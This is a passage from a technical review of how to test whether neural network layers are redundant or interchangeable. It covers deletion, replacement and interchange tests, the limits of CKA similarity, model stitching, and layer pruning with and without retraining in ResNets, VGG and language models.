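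Garcia attributes the tie in Llama-3.1-8B to replacement distances that were already small, with 27 of 31 neighbouring pairs below 0.05. The interchange distance was still lower for all of those pairs, so a gap between the two distances doesn't guarantee a difference in how much damage removing layers does. Garcia also lists a tie for Mistral-7B, but this isn't a second confirmation, because the replacement figures there repeat the results for the layers that interchange selected.

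Results from Pythia-1.4B give better support for using interchange to choose which layers to remove. Removing one, two and three layers raised perplexity by 9.8, 25.0 and 63.0 per cent when they were chosen by interchange, and by 18.0, 45.8 and 110.5 per cent when they were chosen by replacement. Interchange also did better when Garcia repeated the comparison with a different evaluation set-up. The two tests clearly rank layers differently, but given the doubts about Qwen3-8B, the evidence that interchange is the safer guide comes mainly from Pythia-1.4B.

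Perplexity can also hide large drops in accuracy. When one layer was removed from Qwen3-8B on the basis of interchange, the model's accuracy fell from 74.6 to 71.4 per cent on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and from 66.2 to 49.6 per cent on LAMBADA, which asks for the exact last word of a passage.

### Why swapping neighbours disturbs the output less

Suppose layer A runs before layer B, and write their corrections to the same input as f_A and f_B. Let J_A and J_B describe how each correction responds to a small change in the layer's input. If the corrections are small, the main changes to the output are

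interchange: J_A f_B − J_B f_A

replacement of B by A: f_A − f_B

Interchanging layers A and B keeps both corrections and changes only how each depends on the other. Replacing B with a copy of A removes f_B and adds f_A twice. In the toy network at h = 1, f_A and J_A are both 0.1, and f_B and J_B are both 0.2. The interchange terms therefore cancel (0.02 − 0.02 = 0), while replacement changes the output by −0.1 in this approximation and by −0.11 exactly.

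If a layer responds weakly to changes in its input, the interchange terms are small. Garcia estimated the largest factor by which each layer can amplify a small change in its input. In GPT-2-Medium, this factor was 17.7 in the first layer, fell from 1.8 in the second to 0.75 in layer 20, and was 2.2 in the last. In Pythia-410M, the factor rose from about 1 in the middle layers to 12.3 in the last, so an error introduced by replacing a layer could grow on its way to the output.

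An error from interchanging two layers could grow in the same way. It can remain small only if J_A f_B and J_B f_A nearly cancel. They would if the layers were alike, and Garcia suggests they may also cancel when the layers differ. The amplification factors don't show whether the terms cancel, so the explanation is plausible but incomplete.

The gap between the tests develops mostly during training. Garcia measured the replacement distance minus the interchange distance for all neighbouring pairs of layers in saved versions of two Pythia models. The mean difference rose from 0.035 before training to 0.263 at the end in Pythia-410M, and from 0.034 to 0.403 in Pythia-1.4B. A few pairs account for much of the increase. After training, the larger model had a higher mean but a lower median (0.067 compared with 0.148), so the two distances were closer for its typical pair.

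The gap does not seem to come mainly from the way a model encodes the positions of tokens. Garcia first suspected that it did, because the gap was large in Qwen3-8B and Pythia, which use rotary encoding, and negligible in GPT-2, which doesn't. But switching off the rotary encoding in Qwen3-8B made the gap slightly wider, and in small models trained from scratch, the distance between the two layers mattered more than the type of encoding. The table shows the interchange distance divided by the replacement distance, as a mean for Qwen3-8B and a median for the small model.

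| Positions apart | Qwen3-8B | 152-million-parameter model with rotary encoding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| 4 | not given | 1.44 |

A ratio above 1 means that interchange disturbs the output more than replacement. This contradicts Garcia's statement that interchange was not the more disruptive test for any pair. A ratio above 1 isn't surprising, though, because interchange puts two layers in positions they weren't trained in, while replacement does this to only one. The further apart the layers are, the more their new positions differ from their original ones.

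*Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) reports that swapping two single layers in an ordinarily trained language model had little effect, except near the input. When groups of consecutive layers were swapped, accuracy fell quickly as the groups got larger, and with groups of eight it was no better than guessing. Models that had gained layers during training lost relatively little accuracy with groups of up to four. So layers tend to be interchangeable only with close neighbours, and how much their order matters depends partly on how the model was trained.

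### What each test can show about a module

Layers can pass one test and fail another, so each test supports a different claim about a module.

| Test | What a small effect supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The network can do without this layer | Whether the layer duplicates another or simply adds little |
| Replacement | One layer can do the other's work in that position | Whether the network needs the work at all |
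| Interchange | The two layers can run in either order | Whether they do the same work, and whether either is dispensable |

*DeepArc* argues that layers with similar representations duplicate each other's work and are therefore removable. Replacing one layer with another directly tests whether they are duplicates, while deleting a layer directly tests whether it is removable. Even perfect duplicates may not be removable. For example, if two layers each double the margin between two classes, replacing one with the other has no effect, but deleting one halves the final margin.

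Being able to swap two layers is weaker evidence that one of them can be removed. Garcia argues that if two layers can swap places, each contributes almost independently of the other, so removing the weaker one should do limited harm. But layers can run in either order and still interact strongly. For example, if layer A triples the margin and layer B quadruples it, their order makes no difference. Yet half of the final value comes from the path through both layers, and deleting A removes two thirds of that value. Garcia acknowledges that the argument doesn't guarantee that removal will do limited harm.

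Layers with very different weights can behave similarly, so none of the three tests shows that an engineer could merge two layers by averaging their weights. In GPT-2-Medium, layers 4 and 5 are the closest pair by replacement, but giving both layers the average of their weights produced a KL divergence of 1.85, about 51 times their replacement distance.

By these tests, the middle layers of Llama2-7B form a module in which the layers differ from one another but their order is flexible. The argument that an engineer can remove layers because they are duplicates therefore doesn't apply to this module.

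Researchers can run all three tests on a ResNet if they stay within a stage. In a ResNet-110, the first blocks of the second and third stages change the dimensions, so they can't trade places with any other block. That leaves 425 of the 1,431 pairs of blocks to swap, including all 154 pairs that lie within the three largest modules found by Ren and colleagues. The control suggested for deletion works here too. For example, researchers can compare swapping blocks 25 and 26, which are both inside the second module, with swapping blocks 24 and 25, which are on either side of its edge. They also have to decide whether a block's batch normalisation moves with it, since Jastrzębski and colleagues found that repeated blocks worked much better with separate normalisation.

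VGG allows fewer comparisons. Of the 16 convolutional layers in a VGG-19, 12 have as many output maps as input maps, so an experimenter can delete any of them without adding a layer to match the sizes. Replacement and interchange need two layers whose weights have the same shape, which leaves 24 of 120 pairs, nearly all in the last two groups of layers. These pairs would still be worth testing because VGG lacks the residual connections that the approximations for small corrections rely on. If neighbouring layers could be swapped there, the explanation would have to come from what the layers learned.

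## Whether similar representations show that layers can stand in for each other

Ren and colleagues find modules by comparing representations, but in Qwen3-8B, removing layers chosen by CKA score did more damage than removing layers at random. Two neighbouring layers may have a high similarity score because the later one changes its input very little, or because both perform much the same operation. A layer that changes its input very little is a candidate for deletion, but a copy of one layer can replace the other only if their operations match.

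### Similar outputs and similar operations

Suppose layer B follows layer A in a residual network, and h is A's output. B's output is then h + f_B(h), where f_B(h) is the correction B adds. The CKA score between the two outputs depends largely on the size of this correction. A small correction raises the score and makes B easier to delete. But CKA ignores changes of scale, so a high score suggests that deleting B is safe but doesn't guarantee it.

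A copy of A in B's position would receive B's input, h, and output h + f_A(h). The intact network never computes f_A(h), because A runs only on its own, earlier input. A score calculated from the intact network therefore can't show whether f_A(h) and f_B(h) are alike.

For example, suppose that A adds (0, 1) to any input, B adds (0, −1), and A's output h, which is B's input, is (10, 1). B's output is then (10, 0), and the cosine similarity between the outputs of A and B is 0.995. Deleting B leaves (10, 1), an error of 1. Replacing B with a copy of A gives (10, 2), an error of 2, because A and B add opposite vectors.

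In general, deleting layer B causes an error of length ‖f_B‖, and replacing it with layer A causes an error of length ‖f_A − f_B‖. When the two corrections are equally long, replacement causes a smaller error only if the angle between them is below 60 degrees. If they are at right angles, as consecutive corrections in Pythia-410m nearly are, the replacement error is about 1.41 times the deletion error. If both corrections are tiny, replacing B with A may do no visible harm, but this isn't evidence that A can perform B's function.

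Layers can also perform the same operation but have dissimilar outputs. Suppose a representation varies independently in two directions, and layers A and B, applied in that order, each triple only the values in the first direction. If the spread in the first direction starts at a third of the spread in the second, the two spreads are equal after A, and the first is three times the second after B. CKA between the two layers' outputs is only 0.78, although A and B are the same function. With a threshold of 0.9, *DeepArc* would put them in different modules.

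### Long runs of similar layers

The clearest examples of semantic modules are the long runs of similar layers that Nguyen and colleagues found in large ResNets. The team calls each run a "block structure", though it can contain many building blocks. A block structure appears when a network is large relative to its training data. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, networks had to be deeper than on CIFAR-10 before it appeared, so the team added versions with 218 and 224 layers.

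The accuracy of linear classifiers trained on successive layers improved little inside a run, whereas it rose steadily from layer to layer in networks without a run. The classifiers also gave different results before and after each residual connection, which suggests that these connections help preserve the representation through the run.

Nguyen and colleagues then removed building blocks one at a time from the end of each stage, much as *DeepArc* proposes, and left the residual connections in place. Test accuracy hardly changed when they removed blocks from the middle stage, which had a run of similar layers. Accuracy fell more when they removed blocks from networks without such a run.

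This comes close to the control that the tests of *DeepArc* need, but the networks without a run were also smaller, so each deleted block was a larger share of the network. Comparing copies of the same design, trained from different random weights, avoids this problem. The loss of accuracy varied between copies, and Nguyen and colleagues say it "appears to be connected" to how large and clear the run was. This is the best evidence that high similarity can help locate dispensable layers in an image network.

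Similar representations across a run of layers don't show that the layers are duplicates. ReLU set a similar proportion of values to zero inside and outside the run, so the layers inside it still transformed their input nonlinearly. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test replacing one layer with another.

### A few images with the same background

In a follow-up, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced these runs to a small number of images. Their explanation relies on principal components, the independent directions in which a representation varies, ordered by how much of the variance each accounts for. They write CKA as

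CKA(X, Y) = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / (√(Σλᵢ²) · √(Σμⱼ²))

Here λᵢ is the variance of X along its i-th component, and uᵢ is the vector of all the inputs' positions along that component, scaled to length 1. The corresponding quantities for Y are μⱼ and vⱼ.

One strong component can dominate this sum. Suppose the first component accounts for 90 per cent of the variance in each of two layers, and ten others account for 1 per cent each. If the layers were entirely unrelated, CKA would be zero. If they share only the first component, it is 8,100 / 8,110, or 0.999, which would pass even a threshold of 0.99.

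Layers inside the runs had such a component, and Nguyen and colleagues found that removing it made the runs almost disappear from the heatmap. In the follow-up, most test images had small values along the first component, but a few had values orders of magnitude larger. These dominant images had blue backgrounds in one ResNet-164 trained on CIFAR-10 and white backgrounds in another copy trained from different random weights.

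When Nguyen and colleagues left out the 10 per cent of images with the largest values, the run vanished in all three copies they examined. In one copy, leaving out 1 per cent was enough. They also made plain images by filling the frame with the colour of a dominant image's top left pixel. The network that responded strongly to blue had an even stronger response to plain blue images than to the originals, but a much weaker one to plain white images.

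The runs reflect background colour, a real property of the images, rather than noise. But a high score inside a run mostly shows that its layers separate the same few images from the rest. We can infer little from it about how the layers represent the other 90 per cent, and nothing about whether they share a role in recognising objects, so the score doesn't justify calling the run a semantic module.

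The problem may affect *DeepArc* directly. Nguyen and colleagues also found a run of similar layers in a ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR-10 for 300 passes through the data, a combination that Ren and colleagues used. Repeating the *DeepArc* scan without the dominant images would show which of its modules depend on them. It would also help to repeat the scan at different points in training, because a module can keep its boundaries while its representations change. The heatmap of Nguyen and colleagues' ResNet-110 changed little after the 20th pass, but the representations and the dominant images kept changing until much later.

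The runs are also avoidable. Nguyen and colleagues penalised any layer in which the first component accounted for more than 20 per cent of the variance. This eliminated the run without reducing accuracy, which rose slightly on CIFAR-100 and with small training sets. Randomly altering the colours of the training images also weakened the runs. Nguyen and colleagues caution that such changes to training may affect accuracy in other ways.

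The penalty may have made the layers do useful work, or it may have made them look different while leaving them as dispensable as before. Deleting layers from a network trained with the penalty would distinguish these possibilities. Either way, the earlier deletion result still holds, because layers in a run were dispensable even if background colour made them look similar. Spare capacity could make layers both similar and dispensable, in which case a run would be a sign of unnecessary depth rather than a unit of meaning.

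### Changing the score but not the predictions

The dominant images are an example of a more general weakness of CKA. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) recorded the representations of 10,000 training images in the last layer before the output of a small convolutional network. A linear classifier could sort these representations into the ten CIFAR-10 classes with about 91 per cent accuracy. They then shifted the representations of one class in a direction that crossed none of the classifier's boundaries. As the distance grew, CKA between the original and altered representations fell to zero, but the same classifier still sorted both with more than 90 per cent accuracy. Shifting the representation of a single image far enough also lowered CKA drastically.

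A simplified case shows why. Suppose a representation varies equally and independently in 100 directions. Two classes of equal size differ only in the first direction, where one has the value −1 and the other +1. If we move the classes to −10 and +10, a classifier that checks the sign still predicts the same classes, although its probabilities become more extreme. But the first direction now dominates the altered representation, and the CKA between the original and altered representations is only 0.20. Moving the classes further apart lowers the score towards 0.10.

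Davari and colleagues trained a network to imitate its own original outputs while producing a heatmap of layer similarity that they had chosen. Accuracy was 85.9 per cent originally, 85.5 per cent after they made all the layers similar to one another, and 85.4 per cent after they made them dissimilar. When they made the heatmap resemble a carrot or a goblin, accuracy was at least 85.3 per cent. They also removed the runs of similar layers from three wide versions of ResNet-34, and accuracy changed by at most 0.6 percentage points.

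*DeepArc* could therefore find one large module or many small ones in equally accurate networks. This shows that accuracy places almost no limit on what the heatmap looks like. The modules of an ordinary network could still be meaningful, because the extra training changed the weights and may have changed what each layer does.

A score that stays high when the function changes is more dangerous for an engineer who wants to delete layers. Davari and colleagues cite work by Ding and colleagues (2021), who removed low-variance components from a representation. CKA barely changed, although linear classifiers became significantly less accurate. In a simpler example, shuffling the positions in a feature map the same way for every image only reorders the neurons, so CKA stays at exactly 1, but the next convolutional layer receives spatially scrambled input.

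Davari and colleagues say they don't intend to discredit CKA. They recommend using several measures together and taking particular care with models whose training is unknown. They also say that many applications may never involve some of the changes they studied. That is a reasonable defence of CKA for the carrot and goblin examples, which no ordinary training would produce, but it is less convincing for the dominant images, which did arise in ordinary training.

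*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) also argues on theoretical grounds that kernel alignment, the family of measures that includes CKA, can bound the error left after joining two models with a fitted map. If so, a high score would suggest that the join will work, though a low score would not rule that out. But the result applies to models joined by a fitted map, and swapping or copying layers inside a network involves no such map.

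### Joining two networks with a small trained layer

Stitching tests directly whether one representation can take the place of another. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced it in 2015, and Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, developed it as an alternative to CKA. They take the lower layers of network B and the upper layers of network A, freeze both, and train only a small layer s between them. The stitching penalty at layer ℓ is

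penalty = minₛ L(A_{>ℓ} ∘ s ∘ B_{≤ℓ}) − L(A)

where L is the loss or error on the task, B_{≤ℓ} is the first ℓ layers of B, A_{>ℓ} is everything in A after layer ℓ, and ∘ means that the output of one part becomes the input of the next. A penalty of 3 percentage points means that A makes that much more error when B's layers replace its own. A negative penalty means that B's layers work better than A's.

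In convolutional networks, s is a 1×1 convolution with batch normalisation before and after it. It mixes the feature maps at each position separately, so it can't undo the shuffling that CKA misses. It can rescale, rotate or stretch the representation, and discard parts that the upper layers don't need.

Bansal and colleagues trained two copies of several networks, including a ResNet-18, a ResNet-164, a small convolutional network and an image transformer, starting each copy from different random weights. When they stitched the two copies together, error rose by at most about 3 points, whichever layer they stitched at. Stitching a ResNet-18 trained without labels to one trained with labels also raised error by at most 3 points, although CKA between the corresponding layers varied from 0.35 to 0.9.

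Nguyen and colleagues had found that separately trained copies of ResNet-164 had very different representations inside their runs of similar layers. The copies that Bansal's team trained were nevertheless almost fully compatible, probably because the networks differ mainly in directions that encode details such as background colour, which stitching layers can ignore.

Stitching can also show which of two representations is better. When Bansal and colleagues put lower layers trained on 25,000 images into a network trained on 10,000, its accuracy improved. CKA between layers trained on 5,000 and 25,000 images fell as low as zero, which indicated that the representations differed but not that the weaker network's upper layers could use the better ones.

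A trained stitching layer could in principle compensate for any mismatch between the layers it joins, so Bansal and colleagues also tried lower layers with random weights. The stitching penalty was high for later layers but low for the earliest ones. Successful stitching near the input is therefore weak evidence that two networks have learned the same thing.

### What the joining layer can hide

Bansal and colleagues mostly connected layers at the same depth. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, connected layers at every depth, using all 256 ordered pairs of 16 small ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. Measuring depth as a proportion of each network, they found that a late layer of the first network worked well in place of almost any earlier layer of the second, although they had expected each layer to match only one layer, or a few neighbouring ones, in the other network.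 They saw the same pattern between a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-34.

A late layer and an early layer presumably don't do the same job, so low penalties at mismatched depths are a problem for stitching as a test of similarity. Hernandez and colleagues offer two explanations. The late layer may still contain everything the upper layers need, which could be only information about the class. Or the joining layer may have learned to produce a signal that looks nothing like the upper layers' usual input but still leads them to the right answer.

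To test for an artificial signal, they trained a second joining layer to reproduce the upper layers' usual input as closely as possible, then compared the two joining layers' outputs. The output of the layer trained on classification was usually further from that input, but the difference was smaller and less consistent than they had predicted, so they could not conclude that the joining layer was exploiting the upper layers.

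Stitching in the other direction, from an early layer to a late one, did not give the same high accuracy. Stitching this way resembles deleting the layers in between and training a small layer to fill the gap. These networks had only four to eight building blocks, so they probably had few layers they could do without.

The result also depends on what the joining layer is trained to do. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that training it on the correct labels, or on the receiving network's own outputs, can be too forgiving, because the layer may exploit irregularities in how that network makes decisions. Direct matching avoids this by fitting the receiving network's usual representation. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) compares direct matching with stitching, using a least-squares fit to build each feature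 map from those of the other network. But direct matching can be too strict, since it penalises differences that would not affect the later layers' output. As a compromise, the 2025 paper proposes training the stitched network to imitate the receiving network's internal representations from the joining point up to the second-to-last layer.

*Deep Model Reassembly* (Yang and co-authors, 2022) uses a similar idea to build new networks. It cuts pretrained networks into blocks and recombines blocks from different networks, which Bansal and colleagues had suggested stitching might make possible. An accurate recombined network is useful to an engineer, but it shows only that the blocks can work together after any training that the recombination involves.

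A successful recombination wouldn't prove that the new block does the same job as the old one, because Hernandez and colleagues' results suggest that a block from the wrong depth might work too. The evidence is even weaker if the layers above the join receive further training, since Bansal and colleagues found that such training could produce good accuracy even when the lower layers had random weights. Swapping blocks between different networks at similar depths also provides little evidence about whether two consecutive layers of the same network can replace each other.

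Stitching could help answer that question with the right controls. Suppose researchers want to know whether block 30 of a ResNet-110 can replace block 31, which is in the same *DeepArc* module. They could put a copy of block 30 in block 31's position, add a joining layer and train only that layer. But a good result might come from the residual connection and the joining layer alone, so they should also run the test with no block in that position, and again with a block that has random weights. Block 30 can replace block 31 only if its copy does better than both controls.

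## Whether a changed network works only because it is retrained

A small layer joining two networks can compensate for a mismatch between them, and retraining a whole network can compensate for far more. During retraining, the remaining layers may learn to do what a removed layer did. A network that works well after losing a layer is therefore weaker evidence that the layer was dispensable if the network has been retrained than if it hasn't.

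Suppose a network's accuracy falls from 94 to 20 per cent when an experimenter deletes a layer, then returns to 93 per cent after retraining. The fall shows that the trained network relied on the layer, but the recovery shows only that the shorter network can do the task. If the same shorter network also reaches 93 per cent when trained from random weights, the weights kept from the original network may have contributed nothing to the result. Studies of layer pruning, which removes whole layers to save computation, often report only the original accuracy and the accuracy after retraining.

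### Removing layers that don't separate the classes further

In *Understanding the Dynamics of DNNs Using Graph Modularity* (2021), Lu, Yang and colleagues choose layers to remove by measuring how well each layer separates the classes. They run 500 test images through a trained network (1,000 for CIFAR-100). At each layer, they compute the cosine similarity between every pair of images and link each image to the three most similar ones. This gives one graph per layer, in which each link is weighted by similarity. They then calculate the graph's modularity, a term from graph theory that has nothing to do with modules of layers:

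Q = (1 / 2W) Σᵢⱼ (aᵢⱼ − sᵢsⱼ / 2W) δ(cᵢ, cⱼ)

Here aᵢⱼ is the weight of the link between images i and j, sᵢ is the total weight of image i's links, and W is the total weight of all links. The factor δ is 1 if the two images are in the same class and 0 otherwise. The subtracted term is the weight we would expect if links formed without regard to class.

For example, suppose there are two images of cats and two of dogs, each with one link of weight 1. Q is 0.5 if the cats are linked to each other and the dogs to each other, and −0.5 if each cat is linked to a dog.

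Q generally rises with depth, but it levels off or falls in places when the network is large for its dataset. Lu and colleagues treat the layers in those places as redundant. But a flat curve doesn't show that the layers are redundant, because two layers can have the same Q while linking entirely different pairs of cat images.

In VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, the curve was flat in the last few layers. Lu and colleagues removed up to six layers from the end, leaving at least 10 of the 16 convolutional layers. In ResNet-152, the flat part was mostly in the third stage, and they removed up to 30 of its 36 blocks. They then fine-tuned each shortened network with the original training settings, which specify 150 passes through the data, and accuracy changed little. A ResNet-56 pruned this way needed 60.3 per cent less computation and was 93.38 per cent accurate, compared with 93.27 per cent before pruning.

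They give no accuracy between deletion and fine-tuning, and 150 passes are enough to train these networks from random weights. Their accuracies for ordinarily trained networks suggest how much the shorter designs could achieve on their own:

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 50 ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | 93.68 | 70.19 | 85.87 |
| VGG-19 | 93.36 | 72.63 | 87.32 |
| ResNet-50 | 95.38 | 78.03 | 85.04 |
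| ResNet-152 | 95.32 | 78.64 | 87.89 |

VGG-13 has 10 convolutional layers, the same number as the shortest version of VGG-19, but distributed differently. ResNet-50 has six blocks in its third stage, as does the shortest version of ResNet-152. On CIFAR-10, both shallow networks slightly outperform the deep ones without inheriting any weights. The shortened networks' success on CIFAR-10 is therefore weak evidence about the layers they lost. The 50 ImageNet classes would be a better test because the deeper networks have an advantage there.

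Lu and colleagues also removed layers from VGG-11, which they considered to have little redundancy. On CIFAR-10, removing a layer that raised Q by 0.01 lowered accuracy after fine-tuning by 0.01 percentage points, and removing one that raised it by 0.16 lowered accuracy by 0.57 points. On CIFAR-100, removing a layer that raised Q by 0.26 lowered accuracy by 2.11 points. The criterion does identify the layers whose removal reduces accuracy more. But on CIFAR-10, even a layer that clearly improved the separation of the classes was nearly dispensable after retraining, so a small loss after retraining can't show that a layer was redundant.

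### Removing layers that barely affect the final representation

Pons, Yamamoto and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Layer Pruning Through Similarity Metric Perspective*, use CKA differently from Ren's team. Instead of comparing neighbouring layers, they compare the whole network with and without a given block:

1. Record the intact network's representation just before the classification layer.
2. Remove one block, without any training, and record the same representation again.
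3. Score the block as 1 − CKA between the two representations.
4. Repeat this for every removable block, and permanently delete the block with the lowest score.
5. Fine-tune the network and start again.

This criterion measures the effect of deletion directly, so it does not rely on the assumption that a layer is dispensable because it resembles its neighbour. It still misses any difference that CKA misses. The table shows the change in accuracy after the final round of fine-tuning.

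| Network and dataset | Blocks removed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 10 of 27 | +1.25 |
| | 20 of 27 | +0.08 |
| | 21 of 27 | −0.66 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 27 of 54 | +1.16 |
| | 47 of 54 | −0.41 |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 17 of 27 | +0.71 |
| | 20 of 27 | −1.96 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 3 of 16 | +1.11 |
| | 7 of 16 | −0.90 |

Pons and colleagues attribute the gains to regularisation, meaning a smaller network is less prone to overfitting. The extra training could also explain them, since a network that has lost ten blocks has also had ten rounds of fine-tuning. Giving the intact network the same extra training would separate the two explanations.

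The largest reductions are also weak evidence about the criterion. The team keeps at least two blocks in each stage, so only 21 of the 27 blocks in ResNet-56 can be removed. Once all 21 are gone, the same six blocks remain whatever the order of removal, so a random order would end with the same design and possibly much the same accuracy. A comparison with random choice would be most useful when about half of the removable blocks are left, because the criterion has the most influence there.

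### Training the shorter network from scratch

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, ran the control experiment that these studies lack. They took designs produced by pruning, gave them new random weights and trained them in the ordinary way. They trained one set of networks for as many passes through the data as the original large network. Each pass takes less computation in a smaller network, so they trained another set for more passes to roughly match the large network's total computation.

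Most of their tests were on pruning feature maps, but one was on pruning whole blocks. The pruned networks came from an earlier method that multiplies each block's output by a scale and pushes some scales towards zero during training. Blocks with a scale of zero contribute nothing, so the method can delete them without fine-tuning. The original ResNet-50 was 76.12 per cent accurate on ImageNet.

| Shortened network | Blocks left | Pruned | From scratch, same passes | From scratch, similar computation |
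|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-41 | 13 of 16 | 75.44 | 75.61 | 76.17 |
| ResNet-32 | 10 of 16 | 74.18 | 73.77 | 74.67 |
| ResNet-26 | 8 of 16 | 71.82 | 72.55 | 73.41 |

With similar computation, the networks trained from scratch did better at every size. Liu and colleagues conclude that such pruning is valuable for the design it finds rather than the weights it keeps. For semantic modules, the accuracy of a shortened and retrained network would then show how much depth the task needs. It wouldn't show that the deleted layers duplicated others, because a network trained from scratch never had those layers.

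The control also doesn't show that the deleted layers were indispensable. A layer can be redundant in the original network even if a shorter network would learn the task equally well. Only the accuracy immediately after deletion can show whether the layer was redundant.

Jordao, Araújo and colleagues (2023), in *When Layers Play the Lottery, all Tickets Win at Initialization*, went further and removed blocks before any training. They scored the blocks of ResNet-32 and ResNet-56 while the weights were still random, so the scores could not reflect anything learned in training. They then deleted the lowest-scoring blocks and trained the rest on CIFAR-10. The shortened networks matched the accuracy of the full ones.

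Zhang and colleagues trained ResNets with only one block per stage, which performed nearly as well as the full network on CIFAR-10 but had a much higher error on ImageNet. Good results from a shortened network are therefore more informative on ImageNet, where inherited weights can help a shorter network more.

### The dispute over inherited weights

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamical Isometry*, challenge the claim that inherited weights have no value. They argue that Liu's team fine-tuned the pruned networks badly. Liu's team had followed an earlier paper in using 20 passes at a small, fixed learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). Wang's team pruned filters from a ResNet-34 and repeated the comparison on ImageNet. The pruned network reached 72.91 per cent accuracy with the old schedule, and 73.88 per cent with 90 passes and a learning rate that fell over time.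 The same design trained from scratch reached 73.62 per cent.

Across 12 combinations of network and pruning ratio, the pruned network did better in 11 with one of their fine-tuning schedules. The networks trained from scratch had only 120 passes, though, while the pruned ones had 90 passes in addition to the original network's training. In a follow-up paper, *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?* (2023), Wang, Qin and colleagues give the number of passes that would equalise the computation:

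K₁(F₁ / F₂) + K₂

K₁ is the number of passes in the original training and K₂ the number in fine-tuning. F₁ and F₂ are the computation the large and small networks need per image. For a ResNet-34 with about half of its computation removed, and assuming 90 original passes, the network trained from scratch should get about 263 passes instead of 120. The pruned network's advantage here was 0.57 points. Extra training had raised the accuracy of Liu's ResNet-34 designs by about 0.3 points, so equal computation might narrow the gap without closing it.

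*A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023) cites conflicting results on whether fine-tuning a pruned network works better than training it from scratch. In the survey's own comparison, fine-tuning generally did better, with a significant advantage on ImageNet. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018) reports that small pruned networks did well when their remaining weights were reset to their original random values, and worse with new ones. Liu and colleagues found this advantage only when they pruned individual weights and used a small learning rate. With filter pruning, the original random values didn't help.

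The challenge by Wang's team concerns filters, so it doesn't overturn the result for whole blocks. The block result comes from a single network on one dataset, and better training of the pruned networks might change it. But even if inherited weights add half a point of accuracy, the shortened network can reach most of its accuracy without them.

Wang's team also showed that a pruned network's failure to recover doesn't prove that it needed what it lost. They found that pruning makes a network's output respond less to small changes in its input and slows later training. In a simple seven-layer network without ReLU, pruned by 90 per cent, fine-tuning for 90 passes reached 87.81 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits, while training from scratch reached 92.76 per cent. When the team first adjusted the remaining weights to restore the response, fine-tuning reached 92.77 per cent, the same as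 the unpruned network. The adjustment helped in only one of three more realistic networks.

Fine-tuning can also distort comparisons between pruning criteria. When Wang and colleagues used a better fine-tuning schedule with one of the oldest filter-pruning methods, it matched or beat many newer methods on ImageNet. The same doubt applies to the comparisons by Pons and colleagues, who took the results for competing methods from the original papers.

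### Why VGG both fails and survives

The evidence on VGG seems contradictory. Deleting any single layer reduced the accuracy of Veit's VGG to chance, and deleting near-duplicate layers left Zhou's VGG-16 with an accuracy of 14.84 per cent. Yet *DeepArc* claims that changes inside modules are harmless in networks including VGG-19, and Lu and colleagues removed six of VGG-19's layers with little effect.

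Retraining is enough to explain Lu's result. Lu's shortened networks had a long period of further training, whereas Veit's had none and Zhou's apparently didn't either. Retraining may not be the whole explanation, because the designs also differ and Lu's team removed only late layers. But the accuracy of VGG-13 shows that 10 convolutional layers are enough for CIFAR-10, whether or not the deleted layers were redundant.

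However, retraining can restore accuracy without relearning a lost function. In a plain network, each layer can arrange its features in any order. Suppose one layer outputs two numbers, the first high for wheels and the second high for fur, and the next layer outputs the same numbers in the opposite order. CKA between the two layers is 1. If we delete the second layer, the classifier receives the numbers in the wrong order and labels trucks as cats. Accuracy collapses, but both features are still there, so retraining only has to swap the classifier's weights for them.

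This could explain why Zhou's VGG-16 failed even though the similarity scores were above 0.99. In a ResNet, the addition h + f(h) keeps each feature in the same position throughout a stage, so deleting a block doesn't scramble the order. To test this explanation, an experimenter could replace the deleted VGG layer with a 1×1 convolution, like the joining layer Bansal and colleagues used, and train only that convolution. If accuracy returned, the next layer had probably been receiving the necessary information in the wrong form. If accuracy returned only after the whole network was retrained, the other layers probably had to take over some of the deleted layer's computation.

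The project page for *DeepArc* doesn't describe any training after the changes, so it's unclear whether the changed networks worked only because they were retrained. If Ren's team did retrain them, the VGG result is compatible with the failures and is weak evidence that the layers were interchangeable. Without retraining, the result would conflict with Zhou's and be strong evidence for semantic modules. Retraining seems more likely, because accuracy ended near chance in both deletion experiments that apparently didn't include it. Jordao and colleagues excluded VGG from their tests because they considered their form of layer removal unsuitable for networks without residual connections.

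### Brief retraining in language models

Retraining a large language model in full takes a lot of computation, so researchers usually retrain it only briefly after removing layers, a step called "healing". In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024), Gromov and colleagues removed layers from models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters and 32 to 80 layers, including Llama-2, Qwen and Mistral models, choosing the layers by the similarity of their representations. They then stored each model's weights at 4-bit precision and fine-tuned it with QLoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, on 164 or 328 million tokens of ordinary web text. This gives a model much less opportunity to relearn a lost function than Lu's 150 passes did, so its recovery is better evidence that the remaining layers were nearly sufficient.

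As the team removed more layers, accuracy on question-answering benchmarks eventually fell sharply, but the healed models' perplexity changed smoothly, even at the points where accuracy fell. One possible reason is that a multiple-choice answer counts as correct whenever the right option scores highest, however small its lead. If that lead shrinks from 0.3 to 0.2 and then 0.1, the model still answers correctly, although its predictions are getting worse. A further drop of slightly more than 0.1 would make the answer wrong. Stable accuracy on such questions therefore doesn't show that the predictions have stayed the same.

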